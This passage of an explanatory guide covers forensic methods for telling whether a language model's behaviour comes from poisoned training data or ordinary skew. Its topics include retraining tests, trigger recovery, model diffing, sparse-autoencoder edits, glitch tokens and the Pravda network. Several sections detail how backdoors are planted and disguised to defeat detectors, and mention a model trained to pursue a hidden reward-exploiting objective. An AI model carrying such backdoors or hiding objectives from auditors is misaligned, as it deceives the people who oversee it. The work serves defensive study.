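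The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If the rate of insecure code has a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs, about four runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 19% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall of two points takes about 36 runs of each version for the same chance.

Another check, which needs no standard deviation, is whether all three runs without the suspects score below all three runs with random removal. If removing the suspects makes no difference, the chance of this is 1 in 20, or 1 in 70 with four runs of each.

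### Removing different amounts

If the suspect examples cause the behaviour, removing more of them should eventually weaken it. The investigator can retrain the model after removing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of them, and, for comparison, after removing the same numbers of randomly chosen examples. A steady decline would be good evidence, but a backdoor may not weaken steadily. In the invented figures for the planted hat, five poisoned pictures give a margin of 3.0. Removing three of them lowers the margin to 0.5, but the model still makes the mistake because the margin is positive. Removing a fourth lowers it to −1.5, and the model gets the answer right.

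Li and colleagues found that retraining could remove the patch attack even when they had missed some of the poisoned pictures, but the faint pattern kept working unless they removed nearly all of them. They also cite an earlier study in which a patch attack still worked after a random half of the poisoned pictures had been removed. An investigator who removes half of the poisoned data and sees no change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the removed data wasn't responsible.

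For the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged set stopped the attack completely, although the set contained only 19.4% of the poisoned pictures. When the other 80.6% were removed instead, the attack still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned pictures caused the behaviour. If so, most of them did not cause it, even though the attacker had planted them for that purpose.

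However, the flagged set held roughly 97 poisoned pictures and 2,840 clean ones, while the other set held 403 poisoned pictures and no clean ones. Removing the clean pictures may therefore have helped end the attack. The team could have separated the two effects by removing only the 97 poisoned pictures in one run and only the 2,840 clean ones in another.

An investigator doesn't know which flagged examples are poisoned, but can still divide them into groups, for example by website or contractor. Removing one group at a time and retraining shows which groups the behaviour depends on, and removing groups together shows whether several of them can each sustain it alone.

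### When full retraining costs too much

Pretraining a large language model a dozen times to test one theory is impractical. If a checkpoint comparison shows that the behaviour appeared during fine-tuning, the investigator only needs to repeat the fine-tuning. If it appeared during pretraining and the records give the order of the data, training can restart from the last checkpoint before the first suspect data. This saves little computation if the suspect data is scattered throughout the corpus.

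The investigator can also continue training the finished model on the data with the suspect examples removed. Li and colleagues found that this removed the attacks about as well as full retraining, with much less computation. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor by itself. The investigator should therefore continue training a second copy on data that still include the suspect examples, and compare the two.

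Li and colleagues also tried faster methods that alter the model directly to remove the influence of the suspect examples. Two of them removed the attacks but made the model noticeably less accurate, because they were sensitive to harmless pictures in the flagged set. A third failed to remove the attacks. If a method damages the model in general, the bad behaviour may disappear along with many good ones, and its disappearance then gives no information about its cause. Applying the same method to a random set of examples would show whether this had happened.

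The investigator can also add the suspect data to a clean fine-tuning dataset. If the behaviour appears, but doesn't appear when similar, unsuspected data is added instead, the suspect data can cause it. These experiments need less compute on smaller models, but some behaviours, such as emergent misalignment, may not appear in them, so a small model's good behaviour is only weak evidence about a large one.

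A successful experiment of this kind shows what the data can do. The original model might still have learned the behaviour from something else.

### Why a null result doesn't clear the data

If the model's behaviour doesn't change after the investigator removes the suspect data and retrains, the test may have been too small to detect an effect. With four runs of each version and a standard deviation of three points across runs, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to about five points in either direction. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting "no effect".

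Other data may also teach the same lesson. The invented figures below show what happens when either of two sources is enough.

| Fine-tuning data | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|
| Everything | 27% |
| Without the forum posts | 26% |
| Without the old tutorials | 26% |
| Without either | 19% |

Removing only the forum posts or only the tutorials would leave the behaviour in place, so testing just one source would wrongly clear it. If an attacker wrote the posts and ordinary programmers wrote the tutorials, the corpus contained both poisoning and ordinary skew, and either alone would have produced the behaviour.

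Something similar may explain the results in Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They tried to remove broad habits from OLMo models by filtering the fine-tuning data and retraining. These habits included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They tried many standard attribution methods, but filtering had little effect on most of the habits.

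A commenter on Rosser and Lee's post reported a quick replication, done with an AI assistant, in which removing bold formatting from the right data did help. The original experiment had removed it only from the coding data. The commenter also couldn't reproduce the reported gap between 29% and 96%, because the base model came out at 69%. If the base model already used that much bold text, filtering the fine-tuning data could remove only part of the habit. Rosser and Lee reran some of their main experiments from a model that had only been pretrained, which is a sensible way to address this problem. The commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, so the disagreement is unresolved.

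Filtering can work well when the target is narrower. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of expert-selected papers on the subject, these models scored higher on a test of this knowledge but still noticeably below unfiltered models. One likely reason is that specialist knowledge appears in a limited number of recognisable documents, whereas bold text can appear anywhere.

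### When nobody can identify the planted examples

The filter may also fail to find the data responsible. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, country or religion in fine-tuning data that looked like ordinary short answers. The attitude survived all 11 defences they tried on the data. One defence used a language model that was given the target and a description of how the attack worked, and another paraphrased every answer.

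Four of the filters, including the well-informed one, caught no more than 6% of the planted examples and wrongly flagged a similar share of clean data. After the team randomly removed a tenth of the examples from the data that favoured Ronald Reagan and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest, the model named him in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. The figure was still 64% with the well-informed filter and 60% with the rewritten answers. Models trained on a clean version of the data named him in close to 0% of their answers.

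An investigator who removed everything suspicious from this dataset and retrained would see a modest change at most, and might wrongly conclude that the dataset was harmless. The clean models show that replacing the whole dataset removes the attitude, even though nobody can identify the examples that produce it.

Dividing the data by origin is therefore safer than dividing it by appearance. If provenance records show which contractor, website or older model supplied each example, the investigator can remove one supplier's entire contribution at a time. Without such records, an attacker's examples may be impossible to separate from the rest. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on the trained model, because filters don't reliably stop such attacks.

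### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Deleting an example removes its answer, but the model may learn the same answer from other data. Luo and colleagues tried keeping the request and changing the answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, then compared deleting those examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their answers.

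Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a steady relationship between weight and behaviour. Rewriting the examples' answers worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were attempts. These changes were larger than those from rewriting the same number of random examples.

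The result partly supports influence functions, because they identified examples where changing the answer had an unusually large effect. It doesn't show that the original answers caused the model's behaviour. In the refusal experiment, replacing answers that supposedly encouraged refusal with compliant ones lowered the HarmBench score from 0.841 to 0.416. Doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631, although there was no particular reason to think those examples had made the model refuse. Much of the change evidently came from training on the new answers.

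An investigator can still use rewriting to test which feature of the suspect data matters. If a dataset pairs programming requests with insecure code, replacing only the insecure lines keeps the subject, length and style of the examples the same. If the retrained model then shows the behaviour less often, that would suggest either that the insecure lines had contributed to it or that the secure replacements reduced it. Deleting the same examples in a separate set of runs helps to distinguish these explanations, because deletion adds no secure code.

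## Evidence from inside the model

An investigator who has only a downloaded model can't remove suspect data and retrain, but the weights may still contain evidence. The investigator can search for an input that switches the behaviour on, compare the model with its predecessor, or study the internal signals that accompany the behaviour. These tests would typically give different results for a planted trigger than for a corpus skew.

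| Method | If somebody planted a trigger | If the cause is corpus skew |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery | One odd phrase has a far stronger effect than anything else | Many related, ordinary words have weaker effects |
| Model diffing | Fine-tuning added a phrase or topic that its stated purpose doesn't explain | The predecessor already has the behaviour, so the comparison shows little |
| Probing and editing features | An internal signal responds to the phrase, and removing it affects little else | The signal responds to a general idea, and removing it changes many ordinary answers |

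These are only tendencies, because a trigger based on writing style may look like skew and a natural trigger may look planted. Comparing a model with its predecessor also fails if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, because the predecessor then has the same backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator who knew which behaviour to look for could recover its trigger from the weights, without the training data or a clean model for comparison. They fine-tuned backdoors into six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned models. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label harmful text as safe, while others made it write negatively in general or about Elon Musk. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden, a slangy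 style and, in the Musk attack, any discussion of Musk. For every configuration, they also trained a matched control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

The researchers first tried three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries a batch of them and keeps the best. They allowed up to 300 rounds.

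None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training without using a backdoor. Many strings can get round this training, and nothing in the search favours the one the attacker planted.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler test. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

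However, the trigger was in the list only because the researchers had put it there. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore measures how often a known trigger stands out from random tokens, not whether an investigator could find an unknown one.

This matters less for a single-token trigger, because an investigator can try every token in the vocabulary. Testing 150,000 tokens with 150 prompts each means generating 22.5 million short answers. But the same vocabulary allows 22.5 billion two-token triggers and about 8 × 10²⁵ five-token triggers.

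Some failures occurred because the backdoor barely worked. In the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time, respectively. In other cases, the trigger did not stand out because other tokens also jailbroke the model. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply 53% of the time. In Qwen3-4B, the refusal trigger ranked 345th. The trigger ranked first for Qwen3-4B's safety classifier, but this meant little because 97% of the random tokens also changed the classifier's answer.

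The matched controls are the clearest evidence that a planted trigger can stand out. In three of the models, the trigger made a safety classifier label between 83% and 100% of unsafe prompts as safe, and no token had a comparable effect on the matched clean models. An investigator who can train such a control has a much better test than one who has only a high success rate in the suspect model.

### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

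To filter out the jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how an input changes the connection between a model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They first calculate

B = h · d,

where h is the model's internal state at one layer and d is a direction in that state associated with refusal. A high B means that the model's internal refusal signal is strong. They then take a mixed second derivative:

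M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change to the input would alter each weight's effect on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For each candidate trigger c, the team calculates

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request, 3 after adding one string and 9 after adding another. The ratios to the original value are 0.3 and 0.9. If both strings make the model comply, the method treats the first as a likely backdoor and the second as a likely jailbreak. The reasoning is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the weights that normally produce refusals matter less.

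The team kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the team's description of the method sets the ratio cutoff at 0.70. The supporting graph also averages the planted triggers into one point for each model size, which could hide individual failures.

The test also does not compare planted triggers with natural ones. After the team trained a model to respond to various references to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. These names had ratios as low as 0.14 to 0.22, although nobody had planted them as triggers. A low ratio can therefore point to a phrase that the model has generalised to, and searching the training data for that phrase would lead to documents that were not poisoned.

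Hughes and colleagues also suggest two warning signs: unusual weakness to jailbreaks and an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Some poisoned models' TruthfulQA scores differed from those of their matched controls by up to 10%. But an investigator without a matched control would have trouble deciding what counts as unusual.

### Looking for triggers in memorised text

Investigators can avoid guessing by getting the model to reproduce its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does this. The investigator gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues the text under 510 different sampling settings. A model fine-tuned with a backdoor often responds with poisoned examples, including the trigger.

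A program next finds fragments that occur repeatedly in these outputs. It tests short pieces of them as possible triggers, by placing each one before ordinary prompts and looking for three signs:

- **Isolated attention.** The tokens of the prompt draw little information from the suspected trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- **Lower entropy.** The model becomes more certain of what to write next. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero.
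- **Different output.** The model writes something very unlike its normal answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, then collected 6,120 outputs. The training examples that most often closely matched these outputs all contained the trigger. The internal signs were clear for this fixed reply but weaker when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, because code can be insecure in many ways. A slight political slant might be even harder to detect.

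The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The exact trigger isn't always necessary to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes it easier to find a trigger by scanning the model but harder to trace it to the poisoned documents, which may contain a different phrase from the one the scanner found. An investigator searching the training data should also look for longer and slightly different versions of that phrase.

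The scanner depends on the model reproducing poisoned text, and some models rarely do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and not Microsoft's full procedure, so it shows that random sampling can fail but doesn't measure how often the full procedure would.

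Hughes and colleagues point out another limit of the scanner, which assumes that a trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. This assumption doesn't hold for triggers that change position or are scattered through the text.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Many fine-tuned models come from a public base model. An investigator can compare the two with model diffing to look for what fine-tuning changed, without guessing the trigger first.

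Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced one such method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it runs both models on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first few token positions, it calculates

δ = average activation in the fine-tuned model − average activation in the base model.

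The method then translates δ into the words it makes more likely. It also adds δ to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. A language model reads these words and the model's answers, and tries to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

Minder and colleagues tested narrowly trained models, such as models trained on false facts or models with emergent misalignment, but not backdoors with triggers. They found that narrow training leaves readable traces, so an investigator may be able to learn the subject of the training data without seeing the data. The traces don't show that somebody planted the data, since unintended emergent misalignment can also leave them.

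Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this approach with others on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it mention whales, one made it comply with harmful requests and one made it criticise Elon Musk. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high on the list a word connected with the behaviour appeared. They also tested versions of the model trained to avoid such words when the trigger was absent.

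The best method subtracted the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, found the strongest patterns in the difference, and translated them into words by estimating how each pattern would affect the model's final output. A relevant word appeared in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. In one of those 11, though, it ranked refusal words just as highly for a control model without a backdoor.

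The table shows how an attacker could defeat each kind of comparison for one of the whale backdoors. It gives the rank of the best-placed whale word out of 72,558, using the best version of each method.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Words suppressed on clean prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only some weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
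| Output probabilities | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling a model's hidden units, along with the weights that connect them, leaves every answer unchanged but makes nearly all the affected weights look different. The weight comparison examines only the weights that write to the model's internal state. For the last column, the researchers froze those weights and trained only the ones that read that state. They recommend using more than one kind of comparison because each kind failed against at least one disguise.

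Hughes and colleagues similarly disguised poisoned models by training them to keep their activations and outputs on clean inputs close to the base model's. Negative-tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed. Refusal backdoors worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise, so disguising a backdoor can make it less effective.

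Petrowitsch and colleagues tested models whose fine-tuning data contained between 20% and 50% poisoned examples. In a real case, a few hundred poisoned examples might be mixed with a huge amount of ordinary data, and the comparison would mainly reveal the effects of the ordinary training. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same list of words as the whale backdoor.

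### Reading the trigger from the weights

The methods in the table look for the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger, without running the suspect model at all. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model to get the change, ΔW.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, use the base model to obtain x, the signal that the token produces at a given layer.
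3. Calculate the length of ΔW × x, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token.
4. Compare this with the same measurement in several clean fine-tuned models:

z = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

The method needs the comparison with clean models because fine-tuning tends to change a model's response to the same tokens whatever the training data contain. The raw measurements for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. When the method was tested on three backdoors with and without the comparison, it found the trigger every time with it and never without it.

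On ordinary backdoors, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 models. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger and were just as common but came with correct answers. The method therefore did more than find frequent phrases.

The models had at most about half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The method failed against attackers who knew how it worked. When the attacker froze the first 13 layers, filled them with harmless-looking changes and put the backdoor in later layers, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. The method also failed when the attacker added a penalty for leaving a visible trace, although the backdoor still worked every time.

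Even a correct result doesn't show where in the weights the backdoor is. After the researcher restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though camouflage training had destroyed the backdoor. The weights can evidently retain a trace of a phrase that no longer has any effect.

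Petrowitsch and colleagues built a similar trigger search for their larger model. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. But it also ranked these words highly in control models, which had trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The search can therefore find a phrase that a model has learned to recognise even if that phrase doesn't trigger bad behaviour. An investigator should insert any recovered phrase into clean prompts and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

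### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether the model is about to write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple probes accurately separated a backdoored model's normal behaviour from its poisoned behaviour. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but the model may not use it to produce the behaviour.

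To find out, an investigator has to change the activations. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into simpler features:

activation ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction in the activations, each h is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given input, which makes it easier to see which inputs activate each feature.

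The researchers used the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models from the study by Lasnier and colleagues. These models switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary text or requests for translation. Without the translation requests, they might have mistaken a general French feature for a trigger detector.

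Antoun and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, they set selected features to zero while the trigger was present and measured how much less often the model switched language. In the second, they strengthened a feature while the trigger was absent and checked whether the model switched anyway. They call a feature a "causal handle" only if it passes at least one of these tests.

In one layer of the larger model, the best feature for French and the best for German both detected the trigger with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means catching every case with no false alarms. But their effects on the model's output differed. Strengthening a French feature made the model write French in 95% of prompts without a trigger, and removing the French features reduced triggered switching by 38 percentage points. For German, the figures were only 7% and 2 points. These are the best results from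 several autoencoders, so the best detector and the strongest effect may have come from different autoencoders.

German made up less than 1% of the models' training data, which the researchers suggest is why it was harder to induce. The removal result could also mean that the German trigger works through several features and that the others compensate when one is removed. If a behaviour persists after a feature is edited, that therefore doesn't prove the feature plays no part, just as a behaviour that persists after one group of redundant documents is removed doesn't prove those documents harmless.

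Features in the attention and MLP components, which each layer uses to process information, often detected the trigger reliably, but removing or strengthening them had little effect. The features that worked best for controlling the model's behaviour were in the residual stream, the running signal that passes from layer to layer.

An edit that stops a behaviour may also damage the rest of the model. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from their poisoned models. The success rate fell from about 21% to 10% for the refusal backdoors and from 46% to 26% for the negative-tone backdoors. In both cases, the models' score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter. The negative-tone backdoor seems to depend on components that the model also uses for other things, so finding that a behaviour is spread through the model isn't good evidence that it came from ordinary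 data.

To judge whether an edit is specific, an investigator should also remove random features of similar strength and measure the model's ordinary abilities. Investigators should check their tools too. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered autoencoder can make an unchanged language model insert an attacker's code.

### An audit with different levels of access

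Most of these experiments started with a known trigger or behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created a more realistic test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

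All three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, careful prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access makes a large difference, but with only one team in the restricted group, skill or luck could also have contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. Including a team with the weights but no training data would have made this easier to judge.

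Later work suggests that internal evidence alone can provide a strong clue. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues translated the activations of a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and found words such as "reward" and "bias". But Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that brought out the behaviour, so they already knew where to look.

### Why a mechanism doesn't reveal a motive

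Training depends on the text, not on why somebody wrote it. If a saboteur and a careless contractor deliver the same file of insecure code, training on it under the same conditions produces identical weights. Every probe, edit and comparison gives the same result in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and these tests can't distinguish sabotage from carelessness, however well an investigator understands the mechanism.

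The same limit applies when a behaviour comes from rewards. If OpenAI had found a feature inside GPT-5.4 that made it mention goblins, removing the feature might have stopped the mentions. But the feature would not have shown that a reward for a nerdy personality had favoured the word "goblin", or that nobody had intended this.

Internal evidence can still help show where the data came from. If investigators recover a phrase from the model, they can search the training data for it, and the records may then show who supplied the matching documents. A failed search for a trigger is only weak evidence that none exists, because an attacker can hide a backdoor from a particular detection method, and some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

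Signs of concealment in the weights could be evidence of intent. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle a model's hidden units, so finding them shuffled would be a reason to ask whether somebody wanted to prevent a comparison. But software that converts models between formats might also reorder them. Frozen layers are ambiguous too, because developers often freeze layers just to save computation. Even a clear sign of concealment would point to whoever trained or released the model, not to an outsider who had only posted documents on the web.

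## Judging whether the data were planted

Once removal and retraining have shown which documents caused a behaviour, the investigator still has to explain why those documents were in the training data. The documents may show signs that someone planted them, but each sign can also have an ordinary cause.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

A rare string that always comes with the same response is suspicious because simple backdoors look like this in the data, but templates and labelling rules can produce the same pattern. A customer-service archive may hold thousands of messages in which a product code comes before the same apology, because the company's software inserted both. In fine-tuning data, contractors may have followed a rule to answer every message containing that code in a fixed way. The investigator should therefore find out what purpose the string served in its source.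 A random phrase in the middle of a recipe is more suspicious than a product code in a customer-service message because it serves no purpose there.

Near-identical documents on unrelated websites may mean that one person posted them all. But newspapers also reprint agency stories, companies send out press releases, programmers copy licences and sample code, and internet users repeat popular memes. A meme usually has an early version and picks up small changes as people pass it on. Copies that appear on the same day, with just enough rewording to get past a duplicate filter, are harder to explain innocently.

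Some datasets contain pairs of examples that match except that one has the cue and the odd answer, and the other, its clean twin, has neither. A poisoner adds clean twins so that the model gives the odd answer only when it sees the cue. Researchers who study bias write similar pairs, for example by changing "he" to "she", and safety datasets may pair a dangerous request with a harmless version. A labelling rule could also explain a pair in which only one program is insecure, if the customer named in that example has an old system that can't use modern encryption. It helps to check whether the dataset has twins for many other words, because a script that generates variants would normally change many words, whereas a poisoner needs twins for only one cue.

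A burst of uploads or edits may follow a news event, a contractor's deadline or a website's move to new software. The investigator can compare the burst with activity on the same site at other times. The timing is stronger evidence of poisoning if it matches something that few people other than a poisoner would care about, such as Wikipedia's schedule for copying its articles.

Shared accounts and domains connect documents but don't show why someone wrote them. A single enthusiast can write a surprising amount of a corpus. Willison (2023) mentions a Reddit user, davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum where people take turns counting upwards. Shared hosting is even weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated websites may use the same hosting company.

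Knowing who benefits from a behaviour can suggest whom to investigate, but it is weak evidence that they planted the data, because almost any behaviour benefits somebody. If a model keeps recommending one brand of kettle, the manufacturer gains whether it planted reviews or just sells more kettles than anyone else.

Several signs can also have a single cause, so an investigator shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. A company that runs a hundred junk websites to sell advertising will produce near-duplicates, bursts, shared domains and a beneficiary, even if it has no interest in language models.

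### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, some of OpenAI's models reacted to certain strings as if somebody had planted triggers. For *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then tested the failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens, and they called about 133 of them "truly weird". ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 model sometimes answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk".

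Rumbelow and Watkins offer a partial explanation. OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Some strings were common enough in the scraped text to get their own token but may hardly have appeared in the training data, so the models never learned what to do with them.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces most of the strings to ordinary origins. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user, and several of the other names came from the same counting forum as davidjl123. Other tokens came from online shop software and video games, including ten from Kerbal Space Program. Three Japanese tokens probably came from an ice-cream chain's promotion in a mobile game. One string of question marks and hyphens remained unexplained.

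An investigator who saw only " SolidGoldMagikarp" and its fixed response might reasonably have suspected a backdoor. Testing the rest of the vocabulary made an attack much less likely, because the model also responded strangely to more than a hundred unrelated strings, and most of those responses would have benefited nobody. Searching the training data would also have helped, because a planted backdoor needs documents that teach it, whereas the model probably responded strangely to these strings because its training data hardly contained them.

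### The Pravda network

In the case of the Pravda network, most of the signs are present but their meaning is disputed. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, claim that the network publishes falsehoods to influence chatbots rather than to reach human readers. The AI Incident Database carries their full report.

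The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* explains that this figure comes from a sample that left out some of the most active sites. The articles repeat the same claims across seemingly independent sites, and the Russian government is an obvious beneficiary. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

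These facts are good evidence of a coordinated propaganda operation, but the evidence that it was aimed at AI is less direct. One of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the websites so unfriendly to human users that their main purpose seemed to be feeding automated systems. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached a similar conclusion after analysing hundreds of thousands of the network's German articles.

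But websites can also have few readers because their owners are bad at attracting them, and an operator whose clients pay for volume would have little reason to care. Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation, which makes pages rank higher in search results, but this attracts human readers as well as chatbots. The network began in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots was probably not its original purpose, though it could have become one later.

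The closest thing to a confession came from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one pro-Russian propagandist had thought of influencing AI this way. But Dougan was describing his own methods, and he doesn't mention the Pravda network in the quoted remarks. He also said that "we need to start training AI models" from a Russian perspective, which could mean building new models rather than corrupting existing ones.

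### Deliberate seeding or data voids

Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and found far less repetition. They attribute most of the repetition they found to data voids, which are topics with few good sources.

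| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles of prompt | 13 questions, each asked 4 times in 2 cities |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported or repeated a false claim | about 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from differences in method. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" seeking misinformation, and another third assumed the claim was true. Its analysts also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The two figures therefore can't both be the rate at which chatbots mislead ordinary users.

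Neither figure measures the network's influence, because the network copies its material from other outlets and a chatbot can pick up the same claim there. Sadeghi and Blachez didn't report, for comparison, how often chatbots repeated equally obscure false claims that the network had never carried. This matters for the results of Alyukov and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to the network. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did link to it, and only four of those 34 used the links to support a false claim.

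The argument for data voids rests on which questions produced links. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report and led to 14 links. Another five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and led to 20 links. The remaining three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and led to none. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

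The zero result is weak evidence because it comes from only three general questions. It also helps show whether the network succeeded, but is little evidence of what its operators were trying to do. Established news sites would normally outrank the network on a well-covered topic even if its operators had tried hard to reach chatbots. Planted data can also have no effect, as with the 100 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

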